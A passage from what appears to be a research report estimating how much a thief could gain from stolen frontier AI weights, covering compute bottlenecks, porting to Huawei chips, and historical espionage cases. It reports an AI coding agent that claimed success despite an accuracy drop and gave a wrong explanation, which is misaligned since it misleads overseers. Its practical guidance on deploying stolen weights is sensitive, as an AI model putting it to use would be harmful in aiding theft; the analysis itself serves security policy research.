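Small differences in ρ matter a great deal, and for a long time the only estimates came from other industries. Epoch AI, in a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), cited a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

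### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how AI companies had divided their spending. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research.

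Their method relies on changes in prices. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company has a reason to use more computing power per employee, and σ is the percentage increase. It is close to zero if the company needs the two in fixed proportions, and is larger the more easily the company can swap one for the other.

They did the calculation in two ways. In the baseline, K is the computing power available for research. The price of computing fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that computing power and labour can easily replace each other.

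In the other version, K is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as if they could not do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

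The same spending figures therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models. If σ were 2.58, a thief with few chips for experiments could approach the developer's pace by running as many AI researchers as the developer does. If σ were zero, the thief in the worked case would gain nothing from the theft.

Whitfill and Wu also derive the conditions for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that r, the returns to software research, exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, new ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

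The researchers do not choose between the versions. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, the estimate should not have changed when they accounted for the size of training runs, and it changed completely. They also list serious weaknesses, including the small number of companies and much guesswork about wages and chips.

Their figures for research compute are the weakest part. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10 percent. The two sources may define research and training differently. A wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed the same over time, but a changing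 ratio would. It could badly distort the near-frontier version, which in effect treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

No later study has settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* noted that limited computing power for experiments could hold back progress, but left this factor out of its model.

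Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly assigns its teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. Using AI labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Getting more from each experiment

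In his Forethought article, Tom Davidson says he thinks figures from manufacturing reveal little about AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers faster or cleverer. He mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

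Davidson adds that σ tends to be higher when estimated over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust a σ of 0.7 for AI research, but they are not enough to determine the right value.

Researchers can get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, and testing ideas on smaller models. When better software makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The ceiling in the worked case would then rise as software improved.

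Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency does not increase their number because companies use the savings to train more capable models. According to Forethought, if this objection were right, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power and the number of near-frontier experiments therefore fell. Progress did not slow. A growing research workforce could have made up for some of the lost experiments, but not if σ were close to zero.

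Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power went into developing each of 36 innovations behind two leading models of the time, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The analysis suggested that a cap on computing power would not by itself dramatically slow innovation. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the computing power needed had doubled every year. At that rate, a thief with a tenth of the developer's computing power for experiments can run only the kind of experiment that the developer could run about three years earlier.

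Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods work much better in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes an extrapolation in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is 91 times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of the original 2017 experiments, far more than in small tests. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was better but greatly understated by how much. A thief that could run only small tests would miss any method that helps only at large scale.

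In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that such algorithms weaken the case for an explosion but expects the effect to be small. In an invented example, a company uses three times as much computing power for this year's model as for last year's, and its new algorithms appear about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. Tested at last year's scale, they are still 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the gain remains because computing power only tripled between the two models. Companies have the data to check whether the effect is small, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

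Davidson's estimate of ρ rests on a judgement about how much software progress could possibly speed up. If trillions of the best imaginable researchers joined an AI company tomorrow, Davidson finds it implausible that they would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. With α at 0.5, a maximum speed-up of about 30-fold means a ρ of −0.2, so Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The judgement draws partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a lower maximum.

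Within that range, according to the article, a shortage of computing power would probably matter little early in an explosion and perhaps a lot later. The article gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year.

A shortage of computing power for experiments would limit a thief with few chips sooner than it would limit the developer. With 1,000 times as much labour and a ρ of −0.2, the developer becomes about ten times as fast, while the thief in the worked case becomes about 5.5 times as fast. With a ρ of 0, both would become about 32 times as fast. Even on Davidson's fairly optimistic view, scarce experiments could remove most of a thief's potential gain, although 5.5 times would still be a very large speed-up.

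### Running researchers or running experiments

In these examples, the thief's AI researchers use no computing power. In reality, a chip running a copy of the model cannot run an experiment at the same time, so the thief has to divide its chips between inference and experiments.

Suppose AI does all the research, ρ is −0.5, and the thief initially makes the most progress by splitting its chips evenly between AI researchers and experiments. If it instead used 90 percent of them to run researchers, it would make less than half as much progress, because most of the ideas would go untested. Estimates of how many copies a thief could run on all its chips therefore overstate its useful research labour.

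The best split of chips between running researchers and running experiments changes as software improves. If each chip could run eight times as many researchers as before, the thief would do best to move chips from researchers to experiments, until a third ran researchers and two thirds ran experiments. Its research would then go about 2.4 times as fast. With the σ of 2.58 from Whitfill and Wu's baseline, the thief would instead do best to move chips from experiments to researchers, until about 96 percent ran researchers.

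If ρ is 0, the best split of chips between AI researchers and experiments stays the same however efficient the researchers become. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses such a formula, from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if AI supplied all the labour, a thief would do best to use 55 percent of its chips to run AI researchers and 45 percent to run experiments.

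Developers are shifting research compute towards inference. The clearest sign is that OpenAI has increased the share it spends on running coding models 100-fold, but this is weak evidence about σ. The share probably started very low, when the models were too weak to be worth running in large numbers, and any of these formulas would predict a rise as they became useful.

Under full automation, both kinds of input come from chips. A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips and equally good software therefore has a tenth of the developer's research input whatever the value of ρ, and the earlier figure of 32 percent of the developer's pace still holds. The value of ρ does determine how much either side gains over its human researchers.

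### Evidence from the leading developers

New figures from Anthropic suggest that a thief would need much less computing power for the final training run than for the research behind it. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

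Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the Mythos models could have used more.

A Chinese thief with the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger data centre could complete a final training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks if it used 40 percent of the chips' advertised speed. Experiments would take another ten months or more if they used nine times as much computing power as the final run, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. A developer with ten times as many chips could do both the experiments and the final run in about five weeks.

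Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, progress could keep speeding up even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is more encouraging for a thief than Kaplan's point about computing power, but the two are compatible because the algorithms still come from experiments.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic can add chips as its researchers become more productive, and a thief under export controls might not be able to.

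This difference could matter a lot. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and that AI's share falls below 50 percent if the extra computing power is counted separately. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent.

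A thief that copied the model would get its labour but not the developer's chips for running experiments. If AI caused less than half of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, and all of the progress came from better algorithms, the progress multiplier would be at most about 1.3, compared with about 1.7 on METR's estimate.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a rough idea of how much a shortage of research compute might slow AI progress. They propose that AI companies move computing power from capabilities research to uses such as safety research and serving customers. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing power in capabilities research, and they estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A thief with a quarter of the developer's research compute would be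 in a similar position, except that the developer would not be under a cap.

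## What a thief must rebuild around the stolen model

Chips limit what a thief can do with a stolen research model, but the thief also needs software to run it, tools that let it write code and start experiments, and a research programme to use it in. Nobody has publicly documented setting this up with stolen frontier weights, so the best guide is how long teams have taken to deploy large open-weight models. Based on those cases, an experienced laboratory could probably run a stolen model within weeks on Nvidia chips and within a few months on Huawei chips. Training a better successor could take much longer.

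### From a file to a working model

A model's architecture determines which numbers the computer combines and in what order. The weight file reveals much of it, because the file lists the size of each block of weights and often gives the block a name that suggests what it does. In a short forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one participant thought a thief could find some missing details by trying the standard options, but could not work out a whole frontier model that way.

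Another participant guessed that rebuilding a model from a list of labelled blocks could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer had used. At the upper end, the thief would have to reinvent those ideas. The same participant recalled that even Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, took a fair amount of work to get running properly, although engineers had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. A thief that had also taken some of the code would find the architecture much easier to work out.

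The thief also needs serving software, which spreads the model over many chips, groups requests and manages working memory. Free programs already do this for published models. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) found that two of these programs ran it on Nvidia chips the same day.

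Nvidia's own program did worse. It used 4,096 for a dimension that is 7,168 in V4 Pro, so it stopped with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the message but didn't correct the number. For more than a week afterward, the program ran V4 Pro on its default settings without crashing but produced invalid text.

Other programs ran V4 Pro correctly, so engineers could compare the bad output with correct output. A thief with an unreleased model would have no correct output to compare against. The thief would notice gibberish, but a subtler error might only make the model seem less capable than expected.

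### Moving the model to other chips

Software written for Nvidia chips needs changes before it runs well on anything else. Its speed depends on kernels, small routines that programmers tune for one kind of chip. Without kernels tuned for the chip in use, a model runs on slower general-purpose code. On the day V4 Pro was released, it produced only one or two tokens per second for each user on chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. By day 26, AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster, almost entirely by replacing the slow code.

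A delay like this would matter a lot to a thief. With good software, Huawei's data centre at Horinger might run about 400,000 copies of a research model, but only about 4,000 with software 100 times slower.

DeepSeek itself needed months to prepare V4 for Chinese chips. It worked with Huawei and another chip designer, Cambricon, to rewrite parts of the model's code, according to Khaleej Times' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips*. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter commentary, relays a market view that DeepSeek delayed the release by almost three months to do this. The work let V4 run well on Huawei's chips from the first day. The research firm TrendForce notes that chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically lagged by months.

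Outside teams have a harder time. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of the smaller V4 Flash on 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to the serving software. One fault silently corrupted the model's output when work passed from one group of chips to another. Yu also switched off several features that would have increased speed, and set up a program to restart the system whenever it crashed. One of the two services worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests and completed less total work with six.

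Yu got both versions working but concluded that the main burden was engineering effort rather than the price of the hardware. The hardest bugs corrupted numbers without causing a crash, so Yu recommends checking each stage of the calculation against a trusted version of the model. A thief could first get the model working on Nvidia chips, which China has in large numbers, and use that as the trusted version when moving the model to Huawei's chips.

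The software for Huawei's chips has improved since Yu's study. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) called it mature in October, shortly after DeepSeek released versions of its main software libraries for Ascend chips. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve customers on the newer Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported speeds of about 138 tokens per second for each stream of text.

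Anyone, including a thief, can now build on this work. But DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's chips in mind, and an American developer would have no reason to design for those chips. If the developer had built its model for Google's chips, the thief might need new kernels even to run it on Nvidia's.

### Whether AI could do the engineering

AI agents can already do much of the work of moving programs between chips. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to move ten small research projects from Nvidia's chips to Google's. Eight met the researchers' main standard by preserving the original paper's key result or at least matching the code's results on Nvidia's chips. Each project typically took the agent about two hours and $10 worth of tokens.

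The agent also needed people to step in 2.4 times per project on average. Of its 70 attempts, 53 failed, and about half of the failures produced no error message. In a separate test on four chips, the agent reported success although the accuracy of the model it was training had fallen from 86.5 to 84.9 percent.

The likely cause of the drop was a safeguard that limits how much one batch of examples can change a model. On the Nvidia chip, the program applied the limit once to the whole batch. On Google's four chips, it applied the limit to each quarter of the batch and then averaged the results, which is a different calculation. When the researchers asked the agent to explain the drop, it attributed it to the chips' lower numerical precision. The researchers ruled this out because a single Google chip with the same precision had matched the Nvidia result.

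*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied moving training programs from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend 910C. One small training program took 128 seconds on eight Nvidia chips and 563 seconds on eight of Huawei's, or 4.4 times as long. Huawei's chip has about 76 percent of the Nvidia chip's peak speed, which would explain a ratio of only about 1.3. Most of the gap therefore had other causes, and much of it came from software. Across 27 versions of the program, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cut the average ratio from 4 to 2, taking up to 18 hours for each version.

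These were small programs, and serving a frontier model on thousands of chips is much harder. But a model that could automate AI research would be better at this work than Opus 5.5 or Sol. Once a first version was running, the thief could probably use the model to do most of the porting, but would still need engineers who could tell when it wrongly reported success.

### Tools, memory and something to work on

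A model only produces text. To do research, it needs a program that carries out its commands and returns the results, safe computers to run code on, and a memory that lasts from one task to the next. *AI 2027* describes hypothetical agents with several stores of memory, some shared by all of a company's agents. These stores are separate from the weights, so a thief who took only the weights would get a capable researcher but no record of the developer's past experiments, including the failures.

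The model may also have learned to use the developer's own tools during training, and may work less well with unfamiliar ones. The thief could copy the style of similar commercial tools, or train the model a little further to use the thief's own tools. The stolen model could write most of the necessary code.

Good guidance can matter as much as good tools. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, two kinds of agent used the same model and had 12 hours to speed up the 563-second program. A general coding agent got it down to 419 seconds on average. Agents that also studied how Nvidia's software had sped up the original program got it down to 283 seconds. A developer that has used its model for months has probably built up a lot of such guidance, and the thief would have to write its own.

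Finally, the thief has to connect the agents to its own code, data and experiments. An established laboratory already has a system for training models and questions to investigate. The agents may still struggle with its code, since research code often lacks automatic tests that would reveal a mistake. Of the 148 public research projects that Sun and colleagues collected, only seven had tests written by their authors. A novice would have no research programme for the agents to work on. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little from them because it has no major AI project of its own.

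The table gives rough estimates for a thief that has the weights but none of the code. The estimates are judgments based on these cases, and some of the work could overlap.

| Work | Experienced laboratory | Novice | Could the stolen model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a fairly ordinary architecture | Days to weeks | Months | No, but other AI models could help |
| Run the model correctly on Nvidia chips | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 3 months | Only after a first version works |
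| Run it efficiently on Huawei chips | 1 to 3 months | 6 months or more | Much of it, if experts check the results |
| Build agent tools and connect them to research | Weeks | Months | Most of the programming |

A thief who also stole the developer's serving code could recover the architecture and get the model running on Nvidia chips in a few days. All of these estimates could be too low if the architecture is very unusual.

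### The missing recipe

A thief who gets the model running still lacks the recipe for training a better one. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text and code, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each practice environment for reinforcement learning needs a task, a simulated workplace and a way to grade the result. A thief with only the weights would have to build these environments and replace the missing data and training code.

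The thief could start by training the stolen model further. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that a team led by Huawei adjusted all the weights of DeepSeek's largest open model on 1,000 Ascend chips. An outside group can therefore change a very large model without repeating its original training. But the team published no benchmark scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved. Further training can also damage a model's existing skills, especially if the new data is worse than the developer's.

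To train a successor from scratch, the thief would need a full training recipe. The stolen model could help write one, because it could produce training data, build practice environments and grade other models' work. Finding out which data and environments are useful is the hard part, because it requires training models on them and comparing the results. The developer has already run those experiments, and the thief would have to repeat many of them with fewer chips.

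Huawei's chips would make this harder still. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chips had succeeded at running models but struggled with the far more complex job of training them. James recalls that DeepSeek reportedly failed to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek now plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware to train its V5 model in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

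Some laboratories have already trained other models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that understands and generates images and was trained entirely on these chips. Its developers had to adapt their code to different basic operations, different rules for using Huawei's kernels and a different amount of memory on each chip. Memory was the tightest limit on training. A Chinese thief could avoid most of these problems by keeping its Nvidia chips for training and running the stolen model on Huawei's.

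### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even a thief that stole the training code would lack some of the developer's tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but haven't written down. Code shows which settings the developer chose, but often not why, or which others failed. An experienced engineer might know which warnings to ignore during a training run, or which promising results tend to disappear in larger models. People who tried to copy weapons and computers in the past also had trouble replacing this kind of experience.

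The drop in accuracy on the four Google chips shows that a recipe can fail even for someone who has all of it. The agent had the complete code and kept every setting the same, but a detail in how an old software library worked across several chips changed the result. Yu similarly found that the problems with Huawei's chips were hard to find in the official documentation and "costly to rediscover".

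The stolen model might supply some of this experience, either from its training or by running new experiments. A laboratory whose engineers have trained large models would need less of this help, because they would recognise many of the problems themselves. A novice would depend on the model both to make the decisions and to judge whether they were right.

### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen model falls behind as the developer improves its own version. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 makes the developer's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would be without AI. About a year later, the latest version of Agent-1 makes it twice as fast. A thief that copied the first version would still get a speedup of at most 1.5 times, unless it improved the model itself.

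Time spent deploying a stolen model reduces how long the thief can benefit from it. If the model is three months ahead of anything else the thief could use, but takes three months to get running, the theft gains the thief almost nothing, because it would have had an equally good model by then anyway. A model with a one-year lead would still be nine months ahead after the same delay.

Continuing access to the developer's systems would solve much of this problem. The thief could take new versions as they appeared, along with corrections, experimental results and answers to questions that came up during deployment. If the developer had changed only the values of the weights, a new copy would work with the thief's existing software. If the architecture had changed too, the thief might have to repeat some of the engineering. For example, Nvidia's program could run V4 Flash but not V4 Pro, because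 one dimension differed.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal algorithmic secrets and sometimes code for years, since these are easier to take than the weights and the developer is less likely to notice. When the spies take the weights, the theft is quickly discovered, and the American government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. A thief that takes the weights may therefore lose access to secrets and code that would have helped it use them. Banerjee is less sure that a thief gets only one chance, because security is hard and the developer may fail to keep the thief out again.

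### Who may know, and who is in charge

A state that had stolen a model would probably want few people to know. Selling access to it would be risky. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to recognise a stolen copy. Keeping the model for internal research would avoid this risk, but many people would still have to work on it.

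Running the stolen model on Huawei's chips, for instance, could require experts from two organisations. Shan and Patel argue that Huawei has good chips but no frontier laboratory, while DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy enough computing power. The teams that got V4 working also had help from outsiders, including Shan and colleagues, who corrected the mistake in Nvidia's program. Engineers with a secret model would have to disguise where their errors came from before publishing them to ask for help.

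Secrecy also slows research. Teams that cannot tell each other what they are doing may repeat the same experiments. The thief might also cut its computers off from the internet to prevent sabotage or leaks, or because it fears that the developer has tampered with the model. Its agents could then use new papers and software only if somebody brought them in. The thief in *AI 2027* reduces some of these problems by gathering its best researchers in one secure zone, where they share data and ideas, but this requires a government willing to merge competing companies. The developer in the scenario has a similar problem, since it tells only a small group what its best model can do.

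The thief also needs people to direct the agents. *AI 2027* predicts that each researcher will manage a team of AI agents, and that large organisations made up of Agent-2 copies would not work very well. In its scenario, the developer later runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. These copies speed up its algorithmic progress only fourfold, partly because other parts of research hold them back. People also need several days to check the work Agent-3 does in one day.

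The developer has months of practice supervising its agents before the theft, while the thief starts with none. If the thief trusts 100 researchers with the secret and each can supervise 20 agents, together they can supervise only 2,000, even if the thief has enough chips to run 400,000. It could use agents to supervise other agents, but the supervising agents would need to judge well whether the work was succeeding. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the agent predicted a result for 57 attempts, and 40 of them turned out worse than it had predicted.

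## What copied technology did for earlier imitators

Imitators gained most from copied technology when their own engineers already understood most of it and went on to produce their own designs. American mill owners did this with British textile machines, and Soviet physicists did it with the atomic bomb. With computers, the Soviet Union and East Germany kept copying newer foreign machines. A thief who steals an AI research model could likewise go on to design its own systems or keep copying newer ones.

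The table compares seven cases.

| Case | What the imitator copied | What it already had | Time to a working copy | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American textile mills, from 1789 | British spinning machines, then power looms | Good mechanics and some faulty imitations | 1 to 2 years for each | New American machines |
| German battleships, from 1906 | The design of Britain's *Dreadnought* | A strong steel industry and over a decade of building warships | 3 to 5 years | Ships about as good as Britain's by 1916 |
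| Soviet atomic bomb, from 1945 | The American plutonium bomb | Leading nuclear physicists | 4 years | Original fission and hydrogen bombs |
| Soviet Tu-4 bomber, from 1945 | The American B-29 | Experienced aircraft designers | 2 years to first flight | Original jet and turboprop bombers |
| Soviet-bloc computers, from the late 1960s | IBM's System/360 | Capable computers of its own design | About 5 years | Copies of IBM's next system |
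| East German memory chip, from 1986 | Foreign 1-megabit chips | A chip industry years behind | 2 years to first samples | No mass production |
| Chinese stealth fighter, from the late 1990s | Features of the American F-22 | Old Soviet designs and wide access to foreign technology | About 20 years | Still inferior to the F-22 in 2019 |

### Textile machines and the atomic bomb

In the late 1700s Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of the workers who understood them. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left anyway in 1789. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, already owned imitations of British machines, but they worked badly. Slater and some local mechanics had good ones running by the end of 1790.

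Two decades later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills and studied their power looms. By 1814 Lowell and the mechanic Paul Moody had a loom working in a Massachusetts mill that turned raw cotton into cloth under one roof. The mill's workshop later built machines for other mills. In 1828 another Rhode Islander, John Thorp, patented ring spinning, which eventually replaced older methods in most of the world.

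People carried much of this technology across the Atlantic. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), a study of East German spying, quotes a history according to which American agents in Britain looked for both machines and workers who could run and maintain them. A thief who copies only an AI model's weights does not get the people who know how to run and maintain it.

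The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists before it had any stolen designs. Two of them, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the American bomb, gave Moscow a detailed description of it. The Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949.

In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet atomic bomb project at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without the stolen information the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. The project still badly lacked uranium, much as someone who steals an AI system today might lack chips. Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, and the project's scientific director later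 said that this had saved about a year.

Soviet leaders chose the American design for the first test because they knew it worked. Their physicists were already developing a lighter and nearly twice as powerful design, which they tested in 1951. Few of the physicists knew about the stolen documents, so most had to do the calculations and experiments themselves, and they learned to design bombs in the process.

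The hydrogen bomb is stronger evidence that Soviet scientists could design weapons themselves. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for one, but the British arrested him in February 1950, about a year before American scientists found the two-stage design that worked. The Soviet Union tested a design of its own in 1953 and a two-stage bomb in 1955, three years after the United States first tested one. Soviet scientists had no blueprint to copy, though historians still debate whether the fallout from American tests gave them any useful information.

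### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union kept them, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the plane as closely as possible. The result, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

The engineers had the finished plane to copy, but they still had a lot to work out. American aluminium sheet was made in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so Tupolev's team had to choose a new thickness for many parts and recalculate their strength and weight. They also fitted Soviet engines and guns. Suppliers across the country had to learn to make new materials, instruments and electronics, and Tupolev used this experience in later bombers such as the Tu-95, which Russia still flies.

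Copying the B-29 also had drawbacks. Tupolev had to give up a bomber of his own design to do it. By the early 1950s, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets were shooting down B-29s over Korea, which showed that the Soviet Union's hundreds of copies were out of date too. The project taught Soviet industry a lot, but the plane was useful for only a few years.

### Computers that stayed behind

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers of the time were mostly incompatible with one another and had little software. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build machines that could run IBM's programs. Sergei Lebedev, who had led the design of the BESM-6, one of the fastest computers in Europe, argued against the plan.

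The first Soviet copies appeared in about 1972. By then IBM had introduced the System/370, which the Soviet bloc later copied too. Compatibility gave the bloc a large stock of ready-made software, but it also tied its engineers to design decisions IBM had made years earlier. Some original work continued, including the Elbrus computers from Lebedev's institute. The bloc also lagged because its factories struggled to make reliable chips, which original designs would have needed too.

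East Germany took part in the same programme. By 1970 its experts had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year, according to a history cited in Glitz and Meyersson's study.

Memory chips were harder to copy. In November 1986 the director of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, for documents and samples of a 1-megabit chip. Agents delivered several batches of material in 1988, and the company presented its own first samples that September. Japan's Toshiba had been mass-producing such chips since 1986. East Germany never mass-produced them, and the state collapsed soon afterwards.

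The historian Kristie Macrakis called East Germany's computing effort a "fiasco" in a *Science* article excerpted by OODA Loop. Advanced chips required far more spies and smuggled equipment than earlier technology had. Macrakis also thought that easy access to secrets had discouraged the country from investing in its own research.

### What spying was worth to East Germany

Economists can test that claim because the Stasi's database of stolen scientific and technical information survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It contains 189,725 items that informants sent between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and a list of keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industries, from textiles to computers.

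Glitz and Meyersson then compared total factor productivity in East and West Germany. This measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when the industry adopts better technology. They examined whether East German industries that had received more stolen information, relative to their size, closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years.

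The comparison could mislead if the Stasi had sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at information from informants who had been in place since 1970, before the Stasi could have known which industries would do well later. They also used the loss of informants who stopped reporting, often for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one. They also compared West Germany with 18 other countries that had no access to the stolen information, and found no sign that East German spying had helped those countries catch up.

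The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a gain of about 15 percent over productivity without spying, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year.

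Even with espionage, East German industry was only about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, according to the 2017 version of the paper. Based on the published estimate, it would have been about 30 percent as productive without espionage.

The Stasi's main target was electronics, a field where the leaders were advancing quickly. The huge supply of stolen secrets slowed the growth of East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany but did not stop it. The 2017 version estimates that West Germany was 4.8 times as productive as East Germany in this industry in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989, and that the 1989 ratio would have been 6.6 without espionage.

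Most of the benefit came from the items the Stasi graded highest, which were only 2.8 percent of those it assessed. East German industries close to the West German level gained much more from stolen information than industries far below it, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. An experienced AI laboratory would likewise probably gain more from a stolen research model than a novice would, because its people could put the information to use.

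Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. In the 2017 version's simulation, without espionage East Germany would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity by doing more research of its own. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company may have no reason to patent a process it copied, but the pattern fits Macrakis's account. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage was "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

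### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become much harder to copy since the early 1900s because they have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch would have made it easier to see on radar.

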